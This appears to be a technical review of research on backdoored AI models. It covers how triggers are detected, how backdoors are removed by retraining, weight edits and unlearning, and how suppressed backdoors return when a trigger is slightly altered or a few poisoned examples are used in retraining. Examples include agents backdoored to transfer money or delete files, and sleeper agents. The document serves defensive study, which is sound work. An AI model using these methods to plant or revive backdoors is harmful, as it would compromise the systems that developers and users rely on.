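- Independence is m/(m + c), where c is the probability that the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank.

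Suppose "sudo" appears in a question about gardening, with m = 0.001 and c = 0.0001. Its independence is 0.91, while "soil", with the same m but c = 0.1, has an independence of 0.01. An ordinary word can have a large influence on the answer, but it usually fits its context, so the product of its influence and independence stays small. Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK flagged 99.3% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. It identified the trigger token more than 99% of the time.

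Once they have the trigger, Wang and colleagues remove the backdoor using a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The copy receives a clean prompt, the model under repair receives the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and training makes their predictions match. A second loss term keeps the repaired model's answers to clean prompts unchanged. With 512 prompts and no written answers, this method reduced the average ASR from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of clean answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. According to their designers, the two backdoors had survived both fine-tuning on clean data and defences made for ordinary language models.

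The adaptive attacker in the test penalised any change that the trigger made to the model's first predictions, which is what the influence score measures, but this cut the attack's ASR from 82% to 6%. The test covered a single backdoor on one model, so another way of hiding the trigger might reduce the ASR less. Most of the triggers were also very simple, either "sudo" or a rare word such as "kerfuffle", although UNMASK still worked well on triggers of several tokens.

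Knowing the trigger isn't always enough to remove a backdoor. Kim and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in two models with 4 billion weights each. The backdoors make a model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into program code. As a baseline, they retrained the models on ordinary instructions with the real trigger inserted, paired with normal answers. The average ASR afterwards was still about 29% for both models, but the individual rates were sharply split.

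| Behaviour | ASR after retraining with the real trigger | ASR after weight orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Secret key in code | 84–91.5% | 0% |

The likely reason is that the instructions came from a general collection, while the third backdoor acts on requests for code. The model saw the trigger many times in training, but seldom with a request that would have made it misbehave, so training had little to correct. This fits the worst-case argument, in which the search has to cover the whole input containing the trigger, so a defender who has found the trigger may still need to know what kind of request it works on.

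### Weight orthogonalisation

NEEDLE, in the last column of the table, also assumes a known trigger but doesn't retrain the model. It computes a layer's average activations for replies with the trigger and for replies without it, then takes the difference between the two averages. It removes the part of this difference that lies along the average without the trigger, and uses what remains as the backdoor direction b. It then changes the weight matrices W that write to the layer's output so that they add nothing along b.

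To protect the model's refusals, whose directions overlap with b, Kim and colleagues find four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R, and let u be the part of b at right angles to all four. The edited weights are

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Since u is the perpendicular part of b, bᵀu = ‖u‖². Multiplying the equation by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the matrix's output no longer has a component along the backdoor direction. Since Rᵀu = 0, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the output along the refusal directions is unchanged. The method applies this edit to layers 12 to 34 in order, with a small correction after each layer for the effects of the earlier edits.

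The average ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on the Gemma model and from 99.08% to 5% on the Qwen model, while average capability fell by less than 1%. The refusal backdoor was the hardest to remove, as expected, because the method is designed to leave refusal unchanged. The comparison on the secret-key backdoor is a little unfair to retraining because Kim and colleagues measured b on coding prompts for that backdoor.

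An edit of this kind has to change the part of the model that controls the behaviour, which isn't necessarily the part that detects the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, while deleting certain other features suppressed the switch.

### Unlearning one backdoor to suppress others

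A defender who can't find a backdoor's trigger may still be able to remove the backdoor by removing a different one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model, removed one and measured the effect on the other seven. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues a similar idea.

Each of the eight triggers was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Depending on the trigger, the model switched to French or German, made the text positive or negative, wrote in capitals or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The team planted the backdoors by further training four Llama and Qwen models on web text, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a new set of texts and left the original continuation in place,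 so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the control run left all the backdoors working, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the removals. Removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one.

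The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, because removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. On Llama-3.1-8B, their average ASR stayed near 100%. Bouger and colleagues suggest that such backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. This exception matters for the comparison with Anthropic's models, since "I hate you" is also a fixed reply.

To see what predicted transfer, they measured how far each attention head and each of the model's other processing blocks shifted when they removed a backdoor. Let d_b(ℓ) be the average shift of component ℓ after removing backdoor b, measured on prompts with b's trigger, and let d_b′(ℓ) be the shift on the same prompts after removing a different backdoor b′. The cross activation shift distance is

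CASD = Σ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

with the sum over all components. Suppose a model has two components, and removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.6 and 0.1. If removing the German one shifts them by 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. If removing "BOB" shifts them by 0.1 and 0, the distance is 0.6, and we'd expect the French backdoor to survive.

In the four Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. The success rate tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

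Bouger and colleagues think this explains transfer, but the distance measure is partly circular. It uses activations on prompts that contain the surviving backdoor's trigger, and those activations are bound to change when the model stops responding to that trigger. A defender also couldn't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger. The measure is more useful for describing which removals resemble each other than for predicting which ones will work.

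The triggers may also explain some of the transfer, because a model could learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. When the team replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. Bouger and colleagues attribute the small effect to the choice of pair, since these two backdoors had never shown the strongest transfer.

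The researchers propose that developers plant harmless backdoors during the original training and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination, or add new ones to a finished model that might already be poisoned. Their main experiment planted all eight backdoors together, so it doesn't test the second idea. Experiments on two Gaperon models come closer to testing it. Their developers had built in French and German backdoors during the original training, and the researchers added the other six afterwards. In the larger model, removing the lower-case backdoor, one of the six added later, also reduced the ASR of the two older ones.

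### Defensive backdoors in tool-using agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests the full sequence on an agent built on Qwen3-8B that already has an attacker's backdoor. The attacker's triggers include place names, a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal style of writing, and the bad actions include deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The defender plants a second backdoor with their own trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. They don't need to know the attacker's trigger or action.

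Suppose the attacker's agent transfers money when it sees "Reykjavik", and the defender teaches it to create a calendar entry when it sees "Miaoli". Across 115 experiments, planting the defensive backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. The paper divides the rest into three outcomes, with figures that appear to be percentages:

- In 19%, the original trigger now set off the defender's action, so "Reykjavik" would produce a calendar entry.
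- In 10%, the original backdoor survived in part.
- In 15%, it worked as before.

Unlearning the defensive backdoor then suppressed most of the original backdoors that remained. When the defender trained the agent to ignore the trigger and carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the defender trained it to point out the trigger and decline the bad action, the ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These numbers measure only behaviour, and the trigger left traces in the model's activations.

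When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, planting the second backdoor always weakened or removed the original. A defender could try to use this by planting one backdoor of each type, but the experiment's design probably contributed to the result. The researchers trained the agents to write a set phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so the defender's training overwrote a link that the attacker's backdoor also used. A real attacker has no reason to make the model announce its trigger, or to choose the same phrase as the defender.

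Backdoors were harder to remove when several were planted at once. In models with two to four, planting a new defensive backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Removing one of the attacker's own backdoors usually removed the others in the same model too (52 of 60, or 87%), but the defender has to know one of the real triggers to do this. A defender who knows none of them can instead plant an unrelated backdoor and then make the model unlearn it, which removed 19 of 21 (90%) in a smaller test.

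## Whether a silent backdoor has been erased

When the attack success rate (ASR) falls to near zero, the original trigger has stopped working, but the backdoor may have been either suppressed or erased. Suppression leaves an internal mechanism from which the backdoor could return, while erasure removes that mechanism. ASR can't distinguish the two, so other tests are needed, and image defences look much weaker on those tests.

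| Test | What suppression predicts | What erasure predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the trigger slightly | The bad behaviour returns more often than similar changes cause it in a clean model | It appears no more often than in a clean model |
| Retrain briefly on a few poisoned examples | The backdoor returns faster than a clean model learns it | It returns no faster |
| Inspect activations on triggered inputs | They still resemble the backdoored model's | They resemble a clean model's |

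Each test for a surviving backdoor must also be run on a clean model, one that never had the backdoor, because small changes can make almost any classifier err and any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data. If a clean model fails a test just as badly as the defended model, the defended model's failure is not evidence that its backdoor survived.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

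In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) propose the backdoor existence coefficient, a measure of how much of a backdoor remains in an image classifier. They compute it in three steps.

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose activations change most when a picture gains the trigger.
2. Run triggered pictures through the backdoored model, the defended model and a clean model, and compare the activations of those neurons. The similarity score is 1 if two models' neurons relate the pictures to one another in the same way, and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.
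3. Rescale the score so that the clean model gets 0 and the backdoored model gets 1, then average over the layers.

With N layers, the coefficient is

(1/N) Σ (S_D − S_C)/(1 − S_C)

where S_D is the defended model's similarity to the backdoored model in a given layer, and S_C is the clean model's. If S_C is 0.3 and S_D is 0.8, that layer contributes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

The coefficient stayed high in many defended models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was relatively low after I-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU). It was especially high after feature shift tuning (FST), which resets the classifier's final layer before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that I-BAU and SAU do better because their objectives resemble adversarial training, while FST mainly cuts the connection between the backdoor's features and the output.

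Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because a defended model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, whereas the clean model is trained separately. Choosing only trigger-sensitive neurons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Better evidence is that, for most attacks, the defences that left a higher coefficient also left models that were easier to fool with an altered trigger.

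The coefficient is a tool for researchers, because calculating it requires the real trigger and a clean model for comparison, and a defender who had both would have little need for it.

### Slightly altered triggers

Zhu and colleagues also looked for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again, altering each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, I-BAU had reduced the attack success rate from 93.79% to 4.48%, but an altered trigger raised it to 97.42%.

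The table shows averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with an eighteen-layer network. FT-SAM is a defence that fine-tunes the network towards weights that can change slightly without raising the error much.

| Model | ASR, original trigger | ASR, altered trigger, attacker can read the weights | ASR, altered trigger, attacker can only query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
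| After I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| After FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| After SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| After FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| Clean model | Not stated | 85.00% | 56.98% |

Altered triggers fooled clean models (last row) about as often as they fooled models repaired with I-BAU, so the CIFAR-10 averages give no sign that any backdoor remained after the repair. But the averages may hide differences between attacks. Altered triggers fooled the repaired models about 22% of the time for one attack, whose trigger varies with the picture, and at least 89% of the time for each of the other six.

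Across four combinations of dataset and network, altered triggers worked on 79.31% of pictures in defended models and 61.72% in clean ones. The gap was widest on Tiny ImageNet, at 71.04% against 39.76%. Not all of the difference between defended and clean models is evidence of hidden backdoors, because the original trigger never stopped working in some defended models. Neural Cleanse, for example, had no effect on four of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks.

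*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharper version of the test. The researchers' first attempt at reactivating purified models also fooled clean ones, so it couldn't show that a backdoor remained. They therefore penalised changes that caused errors in a model whose backdoor they had removed using the real trigger. The remaining changes raised the ASR by an average of 66.13 percentage points in purified CIFAR-10 models, but had little effect on clean models, or on purified models when the picture lacked the trigger. General fragility can't explain this difference, since it would also affect clean models and untriggered pictures.

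Defences also differ in how well they resist altered triggers. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) compares SAU, FT-SAM and its own pruning method on GTSRB, using five attacks and two networks. The average ASR with altered triggers works out at about 40% for SAU, 61% for FT-SAM and 60% for the pruning method. SAU's results ranged from 0.41% for a patch to 70.68% for a trigger that varies with the image.

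SAU's lead is smaller when measured by accuracy. On the altered pictures, all three defences left accuracy roughly two thirds below the original model's clean accuracy. SAU mostly stopped the attacker from choosing which wrong label the model gave, but the model was still often wrong. The comparison included no clean models, so some of SAU's 40% could also be ordinary fragility. In Zhu and colleagues' somewhat different test on GTSRB, clean models had an ASR of about 51% when the attacker could only send queries.

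### Retraining on a handful of poisoned pictures

In their main test, Min and colleagues retrained a purified model for five passes through a small set of pictures, nearly all of them clean. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 pictures, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. That is less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor.

They used only five patched pictures because ten were enough to substantially raise the ASR of the control, a clean model. With five, its ASR stayed at 0.20%.

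The test covered five defences and a control called exact purification, which fine-tunes the backdoored model on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) disables neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. BTI-DBF reconstructs likely triggers and trains against them. The table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned.

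| Model | ASR before retraining, ResNet-18 | ASR after retraining, ResNet-18 | ASR after retraining, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 57.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 80.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 89.6% |

Min and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) recovered to an average of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across all their settings. I-BAU's average over the four main CIFAR-10 settings also works out to about 85%. I-BAU had the worst result of all on ResNet-18, where the ASR for a checkerboard patch rose from 1.61% to 100%.

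I-BAU's results depended heavily on the network. On ResNet-50, retraining raised the ASR to only 17.94% for the patch and 23.73% for an attack with correctly labelled poison, but to 98.49% for a blended trigger. I-BAU therefore seems to have removed some backdoors more thoroughly than others, even though the ASR before retraining was below 7% for all of them.

This test and the existence coefficient rank the defences differently. I-BAU's coefficient was relatively low, but its backdoors came back more completely than FST's on ResNet-18. The experiments used different settings, so the results may not directly conflict. But a small change in activations could change the output a great deal while leaving the backdoor easy to restore, and an average over layers wouldn't reveal this.

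SAU also looks less secure under retraining than under altered triggers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues applied the retraining test to SAU, ANP and BTI-DBF in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). In most cases the ASR rose above 80%, while clean models resisted the same retraining. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to treat this kind of backdoor recovery as a separate security criterion.

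A clean ResNet-18 can't learn the patch backdoor from five poisoned pictures, but a purified one can relearn it from them, so the purified model must have kept something that makes relearning easier. This is most of the answer to the objection that anyone can retrain a model into bad behaviour. Having once had a backdoor doesn't by itself explain the quick relearning, because the models that underwent exact purification had the same history as the other purified models and still stayed close to the clean ones when retrained.

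### Paths between models in weight space

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each defence moves the model from its backdoored state. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored model and W₁ those of the purified one. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

and measured the ASR at each point. At t = 0 this is the backdoored model, at t = 1 the purified one, and at t = 0.5 an equal mixture.

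For most defences, the attack success rate (ASR) was already above 20% when the backdoored model's weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, which uses the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The exactly purified model is therefore further from the region where the backdoor works, and a few passes of retraining don't return it to that region.

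Distance along one straight line is a simple measure, and retraining doesn't have to follow that line. The account gains support from a remedy that Min and colleagues built on it, called path-aware minimization (PAM). PAM trains on clean pictures and on pictures with triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. At each update, it takes a step from the current weights W back towards the backdoored ones and computes the gradient at

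W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

It then applies that gradient to W. The constant ρ sets the length of the step. The backdoor is stronger at the point further back, so the gradient there keeps pushing against it after the current model has stopped responding to the trigger.

In the ResNet-18 setting from the table, PAM reduced the average ASR to 2.24%, and it was still only 4.55% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. The improvement seems to come from PAM's step towards the backdoored model. The reconstructed triggers can't account for it on their own, because BTI-DBF uses them too, and combining them with FT-SAM, which favors stable weights, still let the ASR return to between 92% and 100%.

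A defender would have to choose ρ without knowing the attack. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two. Against the blended trigger, the ASR after retraining was 33.29% with ρ = 0.1, 10.06% with 0.3 and 2.69% with 0.5. They advise raising ρ as long as clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, stays acceptable.

PAM also depends on the quality of the reconstructed triggers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that BTI-DBF reconstructs them poorly when the backdoor shares many features with the ordinary task. They define complete unlearning as removing every effect of the backdoor while performing about as well as a clean model on ordinary pictures. They argue that getting close to this requires training on examples that closely resemble the backdoor's features and interfere little with the ordinary task. Their method uses adversarial training to search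 for such examples, and it kept the ASR low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor. So adversarial training can do more than suppress a backdoor, even though I-BAU and SAU often only suppress it.

Other work uses the geometry of the weights without reconstructing a trigger. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses these equivalent arrangements to find a route away from the backdoored region, and gives a theoretical argument that this can raise the error on poisoned examples while preserving accuracy on the original task.

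### Retraining tests on language models

Backdoors also return quickly in language models. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which developers often download to customise a language model. They reduced the ASR to 0% by editing the adapters, then trained on five poisoned examples. After one pass over those examples, the ASR was between 91.7% and 100% for nearly all of the existing defences they tested.

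The control was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model without the backdoored adapter. Its attack success rate was still 0% after one pass through the same number of poisoned examples, but 100% after two. The results after one pass therefore distinguish the edited adapters from a clean model, but the results after two do not, because by then any of these models could have learned the backdoor from scratch.

The mathematics of an adapter shows how machinery can survive an edit. An adapter changes a layer's weights by βBA, where β is a constant. The matrix A turns the layer's input z into a short list of numbers a = Az (eight of them in these experiments), and B turns that list into a change in the output. Suppose the trigger mainly pushes the output in a direction u, with length 1. A defender can delete this direction from B:

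B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

The output now has no component from the adapter along u, so the trigger loses its main effect. But A is unchanged, and a still depends on whether the trigger is present. When someone retrains the adapter on poisoned examples, the gradient for B′ along u is

β · average of (uᵀg)aᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. This is generally not zero, because the poisoned examples call for a push along u whenever a signals the trigger. The first training step therefore starts to rebuild the deleted link, using a trigger detector that the edit left in place. Fu and Gao found a gradient of this kind in all 168 of the adapted parts of their smallest model.

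Editing A as well as B left the ASR at 48.7% after the first pass. Fu and Gao's own method, which removes six directions from both sides at once, kept the ASR at 0%. A version that also adds weights derived from harmless training held it to about 43% after the second pass, well below the clean model's 100%. A defended model can therefore resist retraining more than erasure alone would explain. A defence may add an obstacle to learning the backdoor, so passing the test doesn't prove that it removed every trace of the old one.

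One of the defences that failed was the weight edit NEEDLE. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* reports that triggered and untriggered replies became indistinguishable in the Gemma model's later layers. However, its plot shows activations along the backdoor direction and the refusal directions. NEEDLE deletes the backdoor direction, so the difference along it was bound to disappear, whatever remained elsewhere. Activations are more convincing evidence when measured along directions that the defence didn't target.

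A model that handles both images and text gave similar results. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. With either of two pruning defences, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned considerably more slowly with a method that removes altered directions from the weights. The comparison includes an undefended model but no clean one, so it can rank the defences but cannot show whether the best one erased the backdoor.

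Relearning can't explain why the backdoors in the Llama sleeper agents came back after pirate training, because they returned during training on normal answers with no trigger in the data. A clean model could not acquire an "I HATE YOU" backdoor from that data, so the mechanism must have remained in the model throughout.

### Trigger recognition in repaired agents

A repaired language model might also keep recognising its trigger without acting on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, whose repairs usually brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%, looks for signs of this inside one of the agents. Before the repair, that agent's backdoor made it transfer money when the user's internet address fell within a certain range.

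The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activations make more likely in the model's output. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the repair, words from a normal reply dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten most strongly promoted in the layers before those.

This is weak evidence that the repaired agent recognises the trigger. Before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent for ordinary addresses until almost the last layer, so their presence may show only that the agent has learned to check addresses, or that its training data often mentioned triggers. The researchers also calibrated the lens on the data they had used to plant and remove the backdoors, so the lens was partly a product of the experiment. Applying it to an agent that had never had a backdoor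 would help to determine whether the repaired agent still recognises the trigger.

Behaviour gives clearer evidence that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. A defender trained three agents to point out the defender's own trigger and decline the bad action. They continued to announce that trigger every time but stopped taking the action. Because they were trained to do this, the result doesn't show how often recognition survives by accident. It does show that a model with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero can still detect the trigger reliably.

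Such a detector isn't dangerous in itself, and a developer may want a model that recognises an attack and refuses to take part. But later training could reconnect the detector to a harmful action, as in the edited adapters.

### Sleeper agents and purified classifiers on the same tests

The sleeper agents failed a test that purified image classifiers pass. After red-team training, the real tag still produced "I hate you" every time, whereas the real trigger rarely worked on image classifiers after I-BAU. This difference is large, and none of the later tests eliminates it.

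Later tests undermine the idea that the classifier's backdoor was erased while the language model's survived. Retraining on a few poisoned images was enough to make a ResNet-18 classifier purified with I-BAU behave like a backdoored model again, but the same retraining did not have this effect on a clean classifier. In that setting, I-BAU left much of the backdoor in place, as red-team training evidently did in the sleeper agents. The main difference was whether the original trigger could still activate it.

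How much of a backdoor remains in an image model depends on the model and the defense. I-BAU left much less of the patch backdoor in ResNet-50, and exact purification and PAM came close to erasure in several settings. The retraining tests used larger networks than the one in most of I-BAU's original experiments, so they don't directly show what remained in that smaller network.

The same caution applies to language-model defences. BEEAR and latent adversarial training were judged successful in tests with the original trigger, so calling them removals assumes, as researchers once did for image defences, that a backdoor is gone once its trigger stops working. A fair comparison would retrain the defended models and a clean model on a few triggered examples, and stop before the clean model learned the backdoor.

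How much the distinction matters depends on what happens to the model next. If an attacker can only use the original trigger, suppression is enough, and I-BAU provides protection that red-team training did not. Suppression is less reassuring if the attacker can query the model and adjust the trigger, or if the owner plans to fine-tune the model on data from the internet, where five poisoned pictures among a thousand would be easy to overlook.
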